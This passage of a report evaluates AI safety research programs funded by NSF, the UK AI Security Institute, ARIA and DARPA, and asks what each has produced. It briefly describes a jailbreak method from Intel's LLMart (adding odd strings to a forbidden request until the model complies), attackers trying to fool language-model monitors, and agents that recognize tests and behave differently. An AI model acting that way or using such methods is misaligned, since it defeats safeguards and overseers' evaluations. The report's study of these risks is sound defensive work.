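The method depends on most answers being true and the false ones lying further out. If answers differed mainly by topic, the scores might separate history questions from sport questions rather than true answers from false ones. The researchers therefore used 100 extra questions to choose the cutoff, the number of directions and which layer of the model to read. Someone must know the correct answers to those questions, so the method still needs some marked examples, though far fewer than usual.

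Du and colleagues tested HaloScope on four sets of questions. The table gives the probability, in percent, that a detector ranks a random true answer above a random false one. Guessing would score 50.

| Question set | Llama 2 (7B): HaloScope | Best rival | OPT (6.7B): HaloScope | Best rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 78.6 | 68.0 | 73.2 | 63.9 |
| TriviaQA | 77.4 | 76.0 | 72.4 | 71.5 |
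| CoQA | 76.4 | 74.7 | 77.6 | 71.2 |
| TyDiQA-GP | 94.0 | 80.4 | 81.0 | 75.3 |

HaloScope ranked first in every comparison, though only narrowly on TriviaQA. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that people and models often answer with common misconceptions, it came close to the 81.0 scored by a detector trained on labeled answers. It also takes less compute than rivals that have to generate several answers to the same question and compare them.

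In testing HaloScope, the researchers counted an answer as true if a program rated it similar enough to a reference answer, and such programs make mistakes. The models they used had at most 13 billion parameters, which was small even for 2024. The method also requires access to a model's internals, which companies seldom give outsiders. The false answers in the test were mistakes, so the results don't show whether HaloScope would catch a model that was deliberately deceiving its user.

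The paper acknowledges NSF award IIS-2331669 among several funders. This is probably the SLES award, since Li leads the Wisconsin project, and readers can check this in NSF's database. If it is, SLES would still deserve only part of the credit, because other funders also supported the work. *Foundations of Unknown-aware Machine Learning* (Du, 2025) includes the paper as a chapter and reports that it appeared at NeurIPS 2024, one of the main machine-learning conferences. The code is public, so others could adopt it, but this is not evidence that they have.

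### Proving what a network will do

Testing can find small alterations to a photograph that fool a neural network, but it cannot show that none exist, because there are too many to try. A verifier is a program that tries to prove that no alteration within a given limit will change the network's answer.

One of the best verifiers is α,β-CROWN (alpha-beta-CROWN), whose code is public. It draws one straight line above and one below each curved function in the network. Combining these lines layer by layer gives a guaranteed minimum for the network's margin, which is how far the right answer's score exceeds those of the wrong answers. If the minimum is above zero, the proof is complete. If not, the network may still be safe, because the lines only approximate the curves.

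The verifier then splits the problem into smaller ranges, where straight lines fit better. Suppose a network computes x² for values of x between 0 and 2. A line joining the two ends of the curve lies as much as 1 above it. If the verifier splits the range at 1 and draws a line for each half, the largest gap falls to ¼. Mathematicians call this repeated splitting "branch and bound".

Older versions of α,β-CROWN could split only at units called ReLUs, which turn negative inputs into zero and leave positive ones unchanged, so the obvious place to split them is at zero. Many networks, including the Transformers behind language models, also use smoother functions or multiply values together, and these operations have no obvious place to split.

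*Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-Bound for General Nonlinearities* (2024) introduced GenBaB, a method for such networks. It finds good splitting points in advance by minimizing the area between the upper and lower lines, and stores them in a table. It also estimates which unit is most worth splitting, using bounds saved from the first pass because recalculating the whole network for each option would take too long.

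The main tests used small color photographs and let each pixel value change by 1/255 of its full range. For each network, the researchers kept up to 100 images that a simpler method could not verify and on which no attack succeeded. Each verification attempt could take up to five minutes. GenBaB raised the number of verified images from 4 to 60 for a network of sine functions with four layers of 100 units, and from 3 to 72 out of 92 for one small Transformer. Gains were much smaller for LSTMs, an older design for sequences, and the best was from 9 to 14.

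These numbers fell quickly as the networks grew. GenBaB verified 35 images on the sine network with 200 units in each layer, and 22 with 500. The Transformers in the tests had one or two layers, while leading language models have dozens and handle far more complicated inputs. A proof about pixel changes also rules out only a narrow kind of failure. *Science of Safe AI* (2025), the report of the SLES investigators' meeting, notes that researchers often limit attacks to tiny changes of this kind, while in practice rain, fog or an object in the scene may cause the failure.

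*The Fifth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* (2024) describes GenBaB as part of α,β-CROWN, a widely known tool that won the competition that year and the year before. But the developers of GenBaB and α,β-CROWN overlap, so this is hardly adoption by outsiders.

The link to SLES is also uncertain. Cho-Jui Hsieh of UCLA, an SLES investigator, co-authored GenBaB, but that does not establish that the grant funded the research. According to *The Fourth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2023)* (2023), α,β-CROWN could already split general functions in that competition. NSF made its first SLES awards also in 2023, so the core idea probably predates the funding.

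#### From images to controllers

The verifier may be more useful for small controllers. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, explain how engineers can use it to prove that a learned controller is stable. Imagine a drone that should return to a steady hover after a gust of wind. The engineers look for a quantity V, called a Lyapunov function, that behaves rather like energy. It must be zero at the hover and positive everywhere else, and it must fall at every step:

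V(next state) < V(current state)

If this holds throughout a suitable region around the hover, the drone will settle back to it. The verifier divides the region into boxes, computes a guaranteed bound for each, and splits any box where the answer is unclear. A graphics processor can handle tens of thousands of boxes at once. The same method can check that a vehicle stays out of a dangerous area, or calculate where it might be a few seconds from now.

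This is close to what SLES asked for, with a stated safety property and a technique for establishing it. However, the proof applies only to the engineers' mathematical model of the drone. If the model leaves out the weight of a package, the real drone may still crash. The tutorial comes with code and should make it easier for other groups to use the verifier. Developers of the tool wrote the tutorial, though, so it does not itself count as adoption.

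### Small controllers or large language models?

Only two of the first 11 SLES projects, one at Harvard and one at UCLA with Illinois, mainly concern generative AI, or three if Wisconsin's work on foundation models counts. NSF's second round added at least one more. *Improving the safety of LLM foundation models* (Adams, 2024) describes an award to Han Zhao and Tong Zhang of Illinois, who want measures of safety that a computer can calculate from a model's output without human labels. They plan to detect unfamiliar situations, enforce consistent answers to similar questions, and keep answers in line with what users want.

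Other later projects went back to vehicles and similar machines. Peng, Shi and Yang's *Safe Learning-enable System for Autonomous Vehicle* is about how a self-driving car can fail if its model misjudges an unusual scene, its hardware develops a fault or its operating system delivers a decision too late. CPS-VO's *Improving Safety by Synthesizing Interacting Model-based and Model-free Learning Approaches* describes a project on combining learning that uses a model of how a system behaves with learning that doesn't.

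ASSET Center's *NSF Workshop on the Science of Safe AI*, the program of the February 2025 investigators' meeting, lists 21 short talks by SLES researchers. Judging by the titles and the projects behind them, about 14 concerned robots, vehicles, controllers or reinforcement learning. Three concerned generative models, Li's talk covered both kinds of system, and three dealt with other subjects, such as networks that learn from graphs. Researchers from Nebraska and Augusta gave separate talks on their joint project, so the count is only a rough guide to the number of projects or the division of money.

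This balance is unsurprising because, according to *Science of Safe AI*, autonomous systems for control and robotics motivated SLES, and most of its investigators came from control theory, formal methods or cyber-physical systems. The organizers invited specialists in language processing and machine-learning theory to the meeting because they thought the program needed them.

This will probably disappoint anyone who hoped that SLES would mainly address the dangers of very capable AI. But NSF's requirement for precise safety properties favored machines over chatbots from the start, because a verifier needs such a property to prove anything. The meeting's participants also acknowledged that strong mathematical bounds are hard to obtain for language models in practice.

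Cars and power grids can kill people, so making their controllers safer is valuable whether or not the methods carry over to chatbots. Some of the ideas may also carry over. For example, developers can put a separate safety monitor, like the one on DARPA's taxiing aircraft, on a language model that runs commands on a computer. However, listing all the harmful commands is much harder than spotting an obstacle on an airfield.

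Theory about generative models can be useful even when it produces no tool. At the meeting, Hanlin Zhang of Harvard spoke on "The Impossibility of Strong Watermarking". A watermark is a hidden pattern that lets people recognize AI-generated text or images, and a strong one would survive any attempt to remove it that preserves the content's quality. If no such watermark is possible, regulators should not base policy on one. A result like this could prevent a serious mistake, but the effect would be almost impossible to measure.

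### The Systemic Safety projects

AISI's 20 Systemic Safety projects had much less time, at a planned 12 months each. They also look quite different from the SLES projects, since many study workplaces, hospitals or public services, and their most useful result may be a procedure or a training course. Six of the 20 titles refer to AI agents (systems that carry out tasks for a user), so the program covered new technology as well as institutions.

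The UK AI Security Institute published short descriptions when it announced the awards. These give aims, because the research had barely begun. Several of the projects set out to produce something that a reader can look for:

- **Agents that operate a computer.** Adel Bibi, Philip Torr and Adam Mahdi at Oxford proposed to define safety for agents that work through an operating system, then evaluate and certify it. A public test that other laboratories run on their own agents would be a clear case of adoption.
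- **High-hazard workplaces.** The Health and Safety Executive, Britain's regulator for workplace safety, has its own research centre in a project called SAFEHAZ. Researchers often struggle to get a regulator's attention, but here the regulator is part of the team and could use the findings in its guidance.
- **Learning from incidents.** Carl Macrae at Nottingham is developing processes for investigating AI safety incidents and learning from them. The output could be good and still achieve nothing if companies don't report their incidents.
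- **Disinformation in a crisis.** Alexander Babuta, Ardi Janjeva and Sam Stockwell at the Alan Turing Institute, a research institute for data science and AI, set out to study how false AI-generated material could cause public disorder after a security incident. Police forces and government departments would be the natural users.
- **Location from photographs.** A team from Southampton, University College London and Queensland University of Technology is working on models that can tell where someone took a picture. It wants to measure the risk to privacy and find ways to reduce it.
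- **Language models in clinics.** Haris Shuaib's CLIO project at Newtons Tree concerns the integration and oversight of these models in medical care.

Counting only papers would undervalue some of this work. If a hospital changes how its doctors check an AI-written summary, the evidence is more likely to be in its procedures than in a journal. But such changes are easy to claim, so a grantee who reports one should name the hospital and say what its staff now do differently.

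A team with a seed grant and a year can produce a prototype, a survey or a first set of tests, but it can hardly show that a national system has become safer. It is fair to judge each grant by whether it led to a larger project or gave a good reason not to start one. If the researchers studying AI agents in telecom networks found no serious danger, that would also be useful, because AISI could spend its next grant on something else.

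### The Challenge Fund and the Alignment Project

Some of the Challenge Fund's results may never be made public, because publishing a method for bypassing a model's safeguards could help people misuse the model. AISI can use such a method in its own tests without outsiders knowing. It could still report how many funded methods its testers have adopted without describing them. The projects also have no common deadline, so their results aren't all due at the same time.

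Earlier work can be mistaken for a result of an Alignment Project grant. Even the fastest teams are very unlikely to have started before late November 2025, so a paper from summer 2025 is background, even if it has the same title as the grant. The three projects that the AI Security Institute highlighted when it announced the awards show why aims and findings should be discussed separately.

LawZero wants its Scientist AI to track where its training material came from and how reliable it is. Ordinary language models learn from web pages that mix facts with opinions, lies and fiction. The hypothesis is that if a cruel remark is labeled as coming from a character in a story, a model may be less likely to treat cruelty as normal behavior. The team could test this by training two otherwise identical models, one with this information and one without, and comparing how often each picks up bad behavior.

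Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris want to model how an AI system's behavior adapts to its users' preferences over time, and the trade-offs this creates. An assistant that learns a user's tastes becomes more helpful, but it may also learn to flatter. They will probably produce a set of theorems. Even if correct, these may have no effect on safety unless developers can measure the quantities in them and have a reason to act on the results.

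Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli's optimizer, Energy Conserving Descent, predates their grant, so only what they learn from testing it can count as a result of the grant. One test would be to train the same model many times and check whether the trained models follow the distribution that the theory predicts. Even if they do, the researchers would also need to know which of the possible models are safe before they could steer training toward them.

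### Safeguarded AI

ARIA has asked its theory teams to write "a single artefact", about as long as a dissertation, that defines formal languages for describing the world, the safety requirements and the proofs. Other teams in the program are then to use it to build models, specifications and proof certificates.

The theory teams use many kinds of mathematics. Mirco Giacobbe at Birmingham works on "supermartingale certificates". A supermartingale is a quantity that, on average, never rises as a random process runs. It works much like the energy-like quantity for the drone, but it can also account for chance, such as unpredictable wind. Ekaterina Komendantskaya and Robert Atkey are developing a quantitative logic for verified machine learning, and Alessandro Abate's team at Oxford wants to certify the behavior of AI agents.

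ARIA lists at least 18 theory projects and marks at least seven as closed, which can mean either that a project finished its work or that it stopped early. The closed projects include Ohad Kammar's at Edinburgh, on the core representation underlying the program, and Vanessa Kosoy's, on the theory of learning and AI safety.

Each team can publish good papers without the teams ever producing the joint definition, because academics advance their careers more through papers than through shared documents. The number of papers is therefore an especially poor measure here. It is more useful to check whether the common language exists and whether an engineer who did not help write it can use it to describe a real machine. ARIA has also changed the program's plan since it began, so some of the theory may no longer have its intended users.

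### Official evaluations

*Science of Safe AI* sets out the SLES investigators' research agenda for the field. It calls for better benchmarks, research on attacks against AI agents, and languages that can express safety requirements in different settings. The agenda is useful for planning another program, but it does not measure what the first awards achieved. Researchers who depend on public money also have an interest in concluding that their field needs more funding.

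An official evaluation could come from NSF's committees of visitors, outside experts who periodically examine how the agency runs its programs. They concentrate on the quality of the review process and the balance of awards, so their approval would be little evidence that any system became safer. In Britain, an evaluation could come from the National Audit Office, which can investigate whether public spending gave good value, or from parliamentary committees, which can question ministers and officials. A committee examining AISI as a whole would probably ask mostly about its tests of AI models, for which it is better known, and might not ask about the grants at all.

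### Is it too early to judge?

Defenders of these programs can reasonably say that basic research takes time. Mathematicians may need years to prove a theorem, and engineers may need several more to find a use for it. If a funder demanded proof of safer systems within a year, researchers would choose quick, easy projects.

This defense works better for some grants than for others, and it is not too early to ask the Systemic Safety teams or the first SLES Foundation teams for a list of outputs. Even if the 12-month Systemic Safety projects started only in June 2025, they ended by mid-2026 unless AISI gave them more time. The first SLES Foundation grants could last at most three years, so most should have ended by autumn 2026, though NSF often allows extra time without extra money.

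The larger SLES Synergy projects could run for four years, and some work is still under way. GrantEngine, a commercial site that copies grant records, lists an NSF and Open Philanthropy award that runs until July 31, 2027. Researchers on that award plan to test their methods on small-scale autonomous cars. It is too early to judge the Alignment Project's success even by a list of papers, since a team that started on the day of the announcement has worked for less than ten months.

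Adoption usually takes longer than publication. Other groups have had two years to try HaloScope, which appeared in 2024, but the first users of an Alignment Project method may not appear until 2028. Effects take longer still, and there may be no good way to attribute them to a grant. For example, if self-driving cars have fewer accidents in 2030, the SLES projects will be one of hundreds of possible causes.

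AISI could learn more from the Alignment Project by asking the teams behind the 41 proposals it rejected after full review what they did next. If most did the same research with other money, the grants probably changed less than the number of papers suggests. Finding that most dropped the idea would give AISI much better evidence that it paid for work that would not otherwise have happened. The panel presumably preferred the stronger proposals, so the funded and rejected teams are not identical, but AISI could reduce this problem by comparing teams just above and just below the cutoff. It already has their names and plans, so the comparison would cost very little.

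## What DARPA's assurance programs have produced

DARPA's programs should be easier to judge than the NSF and UK grants, because the agency usually sets numerical targets before it picks the researchers and has someone other than those researchers measure the results. Assured Autonomy and GARD have also had enough time to show results. AIQ and SABER are younger, and AI Forge has barely begun.

### Phases, targets and transition

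GARD's plan illustrates how DARPA works. The agency divided the program's 48 months into three phases with increasingly hard tests. Teams first defended models that used a single sensor, then models with several sensors, and finally models that combined different kinds of input, such as video and sound. Teams that designed defenses could not also build the testbed, and a government evaluator devised the test scenarios.

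Scoring a defense took four measurements of a model's accuracy:

- **N:** no attack
- **P:** under attack, with no defense
- **B:** under attack, with an existing defense
- **M:** under attack, with the new defense

DARPA combined them into two scores:

recovery = (M − P) / (N − P)

improvement = (M − P) / (B − P)

Suppose a model classifies 90 percent of images correctly, but only 10 percent under attack. An existing defense raises that to 35 percent and a new one raises it to 70 percent. The new defense regains 60 of the 80 points lost to the attack, a recovery of 0.75. The existing defense regains 25, so the improvement is 60/25, or 2.4. The new defense would pass the second phase for images, which required a recovery above 0.7 and an improvement above 2. The last phase required more than 0.95 and 3, so the model would have to stay above 86 percent accuracy under attack.

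For sound and video, DARPA wanted an improvement score of more than 100 by the end of the program. Teams could meet that target only where the existing defense restored less than 1 percent of the accuracy lost to an attack, because a new defense can hardly restore more than the attack took away.

After the last phase, another organization has to take over the results. Turek told the CSIS audience that this can be the Chief Digital and AI Office, which supplies AI tools across the Pentagon, or a company that turns the results into products. Turek said the commercial route is sometimes the most efficient, because a company with other customers has its own reasons to maintain the software. DARPA counts either handover as a transition, but by the standard used for the NSF and UK grants, it is closer to an output than to adoption, since the recipient may never use the software.

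### Assured Autonomy

Aviation engineers normally trace every part of a program to a requirement. Collins Aerospace's *Run Time Assurance Architecture for Learning Enabled Systems* (2020) explains why this fails for a neural network. Nothing in the network's code corresponds to a particular requirement, and testing as much of the code as the usual rules require doesn't show what the network has learned.

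Continual assurance therefore combines proofs and searches for failures during design with a simple monitor that can switch the machine to a safe alternative during operation. An assurance case, a structured argument that the system is fit for its purpose, brings this evidence together. *Towards Quantification of Assurance for Learning-enabled Components* (2023), a product of the program, describes a "dynamic" assurance case that includes a measure of confidence. For example, if fog makes an aircraft's position estimates less reliable, confidence falls, and the argument may no longer justify taxiing at normal speed.

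#### The taxiing tests

Boeing built an experimental system called TaxiNet for the program. A camera on the aircraft's right wing films the runway, and a neural network estimates the aircraft's distance from the centerline and its heading. A hand-written controller then steers the aircraft. Boeing's main requirement was that the aircraft stay within 1.5 meters of the centerline.

In *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (2020), Fremont, Chiu and colleagues tested TaxiNet in a flight simulator. They used VerifAI, a toolkit developed at Berkeley that searches for conditions in which a system fails to meet its requirements, and varied the time of day, clouds, rain and starting position. The aircraft started up to 8 meters from the centerline and had to come within 1.5 meters of it in 10 seconds, then stay there for the rest of the 30-second run. Boeing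 had not told the Berkeley researchers which images it used to train the network, so they could not target gaps in the training data.

TaxiNet followed the rule in only 55.2 percent of more than 4,000 runs, and the aircraft left the runway in 9.1 percent. The network did badly in the dim light of early morning, and it veered off where another runway crossed and interrupted the painted lines. Its poor performance on clear afternoons was harder to explain because the images were bright. The researchers noticed that the aircraft's own shadow entered the picture shortly after noon, and the problem disappeared when they switched off shadows in the simulator.

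They also replaced the network's estimates with the true position and reran the failed cases. The aircraft then followed the rule every time, so the network was at fault and not the controller. Finally, they retrained the network on the same number of images as before, but from more varied conditions:

| Version of TaxiNet | Runs that followed the rule | Runs that left the runway |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 55.2% | 9.1% |
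| Retrained on randomly chosen conditions | 82% | 3.9% |
| Retrained on evenly spread conditions | 83% | 0.6% |

This is a large improvement from a fairly simple change. A real aircraft could easily encounter the same failures. But even the best version broke the rule in about one run in six, though some starting positions were awkward, and it still handled the runway crossing badly. Like any test, VerifAI cannot prove that no other failures remain.

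#### Monitors and verifiers

Some failures will remain after retraining, so the monitor matters at least as much. Collins Aerospace put a simulated defect into the learned part of Boeing's taxiing system, and its monitors intervened to keep the aircraft safe. Darren Cofer of Collins writes in *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems* that the demonstration included several different monitors, an assurance case based on the system's design, and critical components that the engineers generated using formal methods.

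The basic design already existed. The Collins team followed a 2017 industry standard for keeping unmanned aircraft within safe limits, and the American military already had a system that pulls an aircraft up when it is about to hit the ground. *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (2023) points out that this system contains no machine learning and monitors a human pilot, whom engineers cannot verify either. The paper describes run-time monitoring as the most likely near-term way to certify neural controllers, until someone can prove enough about the networks themselves.

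Researchers can prove properties of neural networks in small cases. Cofer (2023) describes how Collins used a verifier called Marabou on Boeing's collision-avoidance network. The network always turned away from another aircraft that was dangerously close and flying in the same direction. But it failed to turn away when an oncoming aircraft was exactly at the minimum distance, a case that a random test could easily miss.

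The program also tested other vehicles. DARPA reported that HRL Laboratories used computer-checked proofs and a monitor on a small military vehicle that had to avoid obstacles. Vanderbilt University developed ALC, a set of tools for designing and checking learned components, and tried it on an undersea vehicle inspecting structures on the seafloor. DARPA said, without giving figures, that the learned component greatly reduced the time and energy the mission needed. Neema, the program manager, warned after the first phase that the technologies needed important further work before anyone could deploy them.

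VerifAI, ALC and TaxiNet are the program's clearest legacy. *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (2023) uses TaxiNet to test a different approach. The method allows for any error in the network's estimates and derives the conditions those estimates must meet for the aircraft to remain safe, without analyzing the 24-layer network itself. Engineers can then check those conditions while the aircraft moves. This is modest adoption by researchers who needed a realistic problem, and it is much weaker evidence than an airline or a military unit relying on the program's tools would be.

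### GARD

#### How an image can fool a model

A very simple classifier for pictures of 100 by 100 pixels could multiply the brightness of each of the 10,000 pixels, from 0 to 255, by a weight of either +0.01 or −0.01 and add up the results. A positive total would mean "tank" and a negative total would mean "school bus". A photograph of a tank might score +150.

An attacker who knows the weights darkens every pixel with a positive weight by two levels and brightens every other pixel by two levels. Each change lowers the total by 0.02, but together they lower it by 200. The new total is −50, and the classifier labels the photograph a school bus. A person would probably see no difference between the two photographs.

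A sticker instead makes large changes to a small area. If it alters 100 pixels by 200 levels each, all in the harmful direction, it also lowers the total by 200. Real networks are more complicated, but an attacker with full access to the model can calculate which way to change each pixel, make a small change, and repeat. An attacker without that access can query the model many times or develop the attack on a similar one.

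The example also shows why defenses tend to be narrow. When GARD began, the best-known method was to train the model on altered images, but DARPA thought it worked only against the kind of alteration the developers had chosen. Training the classifier to ignore two-level changes would do little against the sticker.

#### Armory and the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox

GARD's most durable products are probably its test tools. The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox is an open library of attacks and defenses that IBM started before the program and developed further with GARD's support. Armory, a platform that Two Six Technologies built for GARD, runs tests using the dataset, model, attack and defense that a researcher chooses. It runs each test in a container, a package that fixes the versions of all the software, so that another laboratory can repeat the test under the same conditions.

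Before such tools existed, researchers often tested a new defense against attacks they had written themselves, and a weak attack makes any defense look good. A shared library makes it harder to rely on weak attacks, whether deliberately or by accident. DARPA also wanted tests with physical objects, because a sticker used as an attack has to work from different angles and in different light. It asked teams to report how much computing a defense needed as well.

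#### The handover to the Pentagon

In March 2024, Turek announced that DARPA had given some of GARD's tools to the Chief Digital and AI Office. According to DefenseScoop, the office could customize them for military use, while the open-source versions remained available to everyone. Turek did not name any weapon or other system the tools now protect, and little is publicly known about what the office has done with them.

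A presentation from a year later suggests that they had not solved the military's problem. In *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)*, Bastian (2025) told companies interested in DARPA's next program that the Pentagon had no adequate tools for testing AI systems against attack in the field. The slide on this gap links to the toolbox's documentation. Bastian also wrote that the military was using AI on the battlefield "without knowing the risks".

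DARPA had planned GARD as basic research and excluded attacks on actual military systems, so a gap between the laboratory and the field was likely from the start and not necessarily a failure of the program. Still, the gap makes the 2024 transition look like an early step toward use.

#### Did the defenses hold?

Turek called GARD's defenses "state-of-the-art", which means they did better than other defenses but may still have failed to stop most attacks. The phase scores for recovery and improvement would be far more informative, and DARPA could publish them without revealing anything about military systems.

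For now, defenses warrant caution because an attacker who knows how one works can design an attack around it, and researchers have broken many published defenses this way. When DARPA launched the program, it described an arms race in which each new defense led to an attack that could bypass it.

GARD's rules gave only partial protection against this problem. Its teams had to use published attacks rather than invent new ones. The testbed's builders added attacks as other researchers published them, so the tests became harder over the four years. Still, a high score meant only that a defense resisted the attacks known at the time. Now that the program is over, someone has to keep adding new attacks to the library and rerunning old defenses against them, which is useful work but seldom leads to a prominent paper.

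### AIQ

AIQ is supposed to show that mathematics can predict what a generative model will do. DARPA planned two 18-month phases, each ending with an evaluation. It told bidders to assume a start in January 2025, but signed a contract with the research institute SRI International on May 15, according to the award notice. Counting from that date, the first phase ended in November 2026 and the second will run until May 2028.

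The program's main product so far is MAGNET, Kitware's toolkit for testing the theorists' predictions. A theorist writes a claim and its assumptions on an "evaluation card". The claim might be that a model's score on reworded arithmetic questions will stay within 5 percent of a predicted value. MAGNET then runs the experiment and reports whether the claim held. *MAGNET*, a workshop paper from late 2025, describes the toolkit as a prototype and its contents as an "early-stage vision".

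By August 2026, Kitware's *Advancing the Science of Foundation Model Performance at ICML 2026* (2026) had reported a workshop in Seoul with more than 100 accepted papers. Several of the workshop's organizers also work on AIQ. The workshop shows that the subject interests researchers, but most of the papers may have no connection to DARPA funding. Shafto, the program manager, also presented work that uses AI to translate theories into Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. This work complements MAGNET because Lean can establish that a prediction follows from its assumptions, while MAGNET can test whether the prediction holds for an actual model.

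A more informative measure would be how many of the theorists' predictions came within 5 percent, and on which models. DARPA listed Llama, Phi-2 and Stable Diffusion among the models for testing in its call, and all three are now old. A theory that works for these may fail for models that reason at length or use tools. Kitware has said it will test the theories on current, full-scale models, which should help show whether they still work.

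Even a successful prediction would be a limited guarantee. Suppose AIQ correctly predicts that a model will get 98 of 100 questions about drug doses right. A hospital could use the expected error rate to decide whether to use the model at all, but it still would not know which two answers were wrong.

### SABER

SABER tests whether a trained attack team with good tools can assess battlefield AI better than a team without them. Bastian planned two nine-month exercises within a 24-month program. In one, the attackers try to slow or stop a driverless ground vehicle crossing difficult terrain. In the other, they try to make an autonomous drone fail its mission. They may combine stickers and other physical tricks with hacking, electronic interference and attacks on the model itself.

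The program scores the attack team with this formula:

R = 1 / (θ₁P + θ₂T + θ₃C)

P is the fraction of its normal performance that the vehicle retains under attack. T and C are the time and cost of preparing the attack, on a common scale, and the three weights θ add up to one. If an attack cuts a vehicle's average speed from 20 to 12 km/h, P is 0.6. If T and C are also 0.6, R is about 1.67. The team has to raise R by 20 percent by the third of four experiments, which in this example means lowering the weighted average from 0.6 to 0.5.

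A team can reach that target by working faster or more cheaply, without doing more damage to the vehicle. This makes sense for an enemy with a limited budget, but a score of 2 could describe either a devastating attack or a cheap nuisance. DARPA should therefore report P, T and C separately if it wants commanders to know how vulnerable their vehicles are.

As of late 2026, DARPA has published aims and plans for SABER but no results. As with the Challenge Fund, some results may stay secret, since part of the program is classified. The agency could still report how much R rose, or whether the exercises led the military to change a system. Without such information, outsiders will have little basis for judging the program.

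### AI Forge

AI Forge has no research results yet. Its website listed no published outcomes in late August 2026 and still named no projects in late November. Each project is to end with a demonstration to the governing council, and even teams that signed their 12-month agreements in December 2026 would not give theirs until December 2027.

Possible users can follow the program's projects from the start because its government sponsors include the Chief Digital and AI Office, the Army, the Navy and the Air Force. This is an advantage over GARD, where the handover came near the end.

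### Do the results carry over to language models?

Assured Autonomy and GARD produced work mostly for vehicles and image classifiers. Many people concerned about AI safety today worry more about large language models and the agents built from them. If the earlier results carry over to these systems, DARPA has already paid for much of the groundwork.

The test platforms carry over best to language models. A library of attacks, a common set of tasks and a separate evaluator are as useful for chatbots as for cameras. Intel, which led one of the GARD teams, later released a toolkit for attacking language models. *LLMart*, by Cornelius, Arvinte and colleagues, describes it. An attacker can add a string of odd-looking characters to a forbidden request and keep changing it until the model complies. This resembles adjusting the pixels in the tank photograph, except that the attacker has to swap whole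 pieces of text instead of making tiny changes in brightness. The approach is clearly similar, though Intel's role in both projects does not prove that GARD led to LLMart.

Run-time monitors, which DARPA tested on aircraft, have also been developed for language models. *Beyond Linear Probes* (2025) presents a monitor that reads a language model's internal activity and can use more computation on cases that are hard to judge. Adel Bibi, one of the researchers, credits a British grant, AISI's Systemic Safety grant, with helping to fund the work.

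The aircraft's monitor is valuable because it is much simpler than the network it watches, and engineers can prove properties of it. But a monitor that judges language usually has to be a learned model itself, so it makes its own mistakes, and an attacker can try to fool it and the model it watches at the same time.

False alarms are also a bigger problem for a chatbot than for an aircraft, which loses a minute if it stops for an imaginary obstacle. Suppose 100 of a million requests to a chatbot are harmful, and a monitor catches 95 of them but also flags 1 percent of the harmless ones. The company would have to deal with about 10,000 false alarms to stop 95 harmful requests.

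The assurance case format carries over easily to AI agents because an argument with evidence does not require a mathematical proof. DARPA already asks AI Forge researchers for tests that could feed an assurance case for AI agents, alongside evidence from monitoring and containment. Finding evidence that deserves confidence is harder. The agency acknowledges that today's benchmarks do not reliably predict how agents perform in the real world, and that a capable agent may learn to recognize a test and behave differently. TaxiNet could not recognize a test, so its simulator results did not carry that second risk.

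The mathematical guarantees are the hardest results to apply to chatbots, mainly because they require a precisely defined safety property, which is also what steered SLES toward machines. Misleading a user is hard to define that precisely, because it depends on what the user knows, what they asked for and what a reasonable person would conclude from the answer.

The range of inputs is also a problem. Berkeley's researchers could describe their simulated taxiing conditions with six quantities and search them fairly thoroughly. A language model may receive any text in any language, including documents that an attacker has written for it. Text also has no good equivalent of a small change to an image. If every pixel in a picture of a tank changes by two levels, the picture still looks like a tank and the right answer stays the same. Adding the word "not" to a sentence can reverse its meaning,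 and a model that ignored the change would be wrong.

The University of Maryland's *UMD Researchers Part of Team Receiving $1.8M DARPA Award* describes a project on guarantees for language models that will use "smoothing". With images, this typically means classifying many slightly noisy copies of a picture and taking the majority answer. If the majority is large enough, one can prove that no small alteration to the picture would change that answer. The team hopes to keep a language model's answers stable when someone rephrases a question. They will first need a definition of rephrasing precise enough to use in a proof, and it will probably leave out many of the changes a determined attacker would try.

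The central idea of Assured Autonomy was to prove something about the monitor when engineers could not prove enough about the network. Engineers could reuse that idea more easily for agents that act through software tools than for chatbots. A company can require that an agent read files in only one folder, spend no more than $100 and never send email outside the firm. These rules are nearly as precise as a limit on distance from a centerline, and a simple program can enforce them without analyzing the agent's reasoning. They cannot prevent every harm, since an agent may still write a misleading report with the files it is allowed to read.

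Such a monitor also needs a safe alternative to switch to. The taxiing aircraft could stop and wait, but an agent that has moved half of a company's customer records to a new database may do more damage by stopping than by continuing. Engineers would have to design that task so that someone can interrupt or undo it at any point. AI Forge's challenge on correcting agents while they run also covers this problem, because DARPA wants operators to be able to pause an agent without disrupting a fast-moving mission.

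## Whether the programs continue after the first round

Much of the research these programs funded needs more money before anyone can use it. For example, HaloScope still has to be tested on larger models, and a one-year study of AI in hospitals may find a problem that takes three more years to solve. Five of the ten programs announced or planned a later round. By early December 2026, NSF had held its second round and AI Forge was preparing one. ARIA had dropped two planned rounds and opened calls on a different subject. AISI had promised later rounds of two funds but had opened neither.

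### NSF's program

NSF promised two deadlines for SLES and held both, but it never promised a third. It has since archived the call, and its page for the program lists no successor. The contacts on that page come from three computing divisions, so the subject was no single division's main business once the money ran out. A researcher with a similar idea can still apply to NSF's general computing programs, but the proposal would compete with work on databases and networks, and those programs reserve no money for safety.

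AI Forge is the closest thing to a successor to SLES that NSF supports. Both programs cover ways to inspect a model's internal logic, but AI Forge funds projects for 12 months, while SLES funded them for up to four years, and AI Forge's challenges come from national security. Most SLES investigators work on controllers for vehicles and other machines, so little in AI Forge's agenda would continue their projects. NSF may have moved some of its safety funding to AI Forge, but nothing on the SLES page suggests that it did.

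### AISI's two smaller funds

In its May 2024 notice for the Systemic Safety Grants, the AI Safety Institute said it expected to make about 20 "exploratory or proof-of-concept grants" and then invite bids for "more substantial proposals". It made the 20 grants, but no call for the larger ones has appeared.

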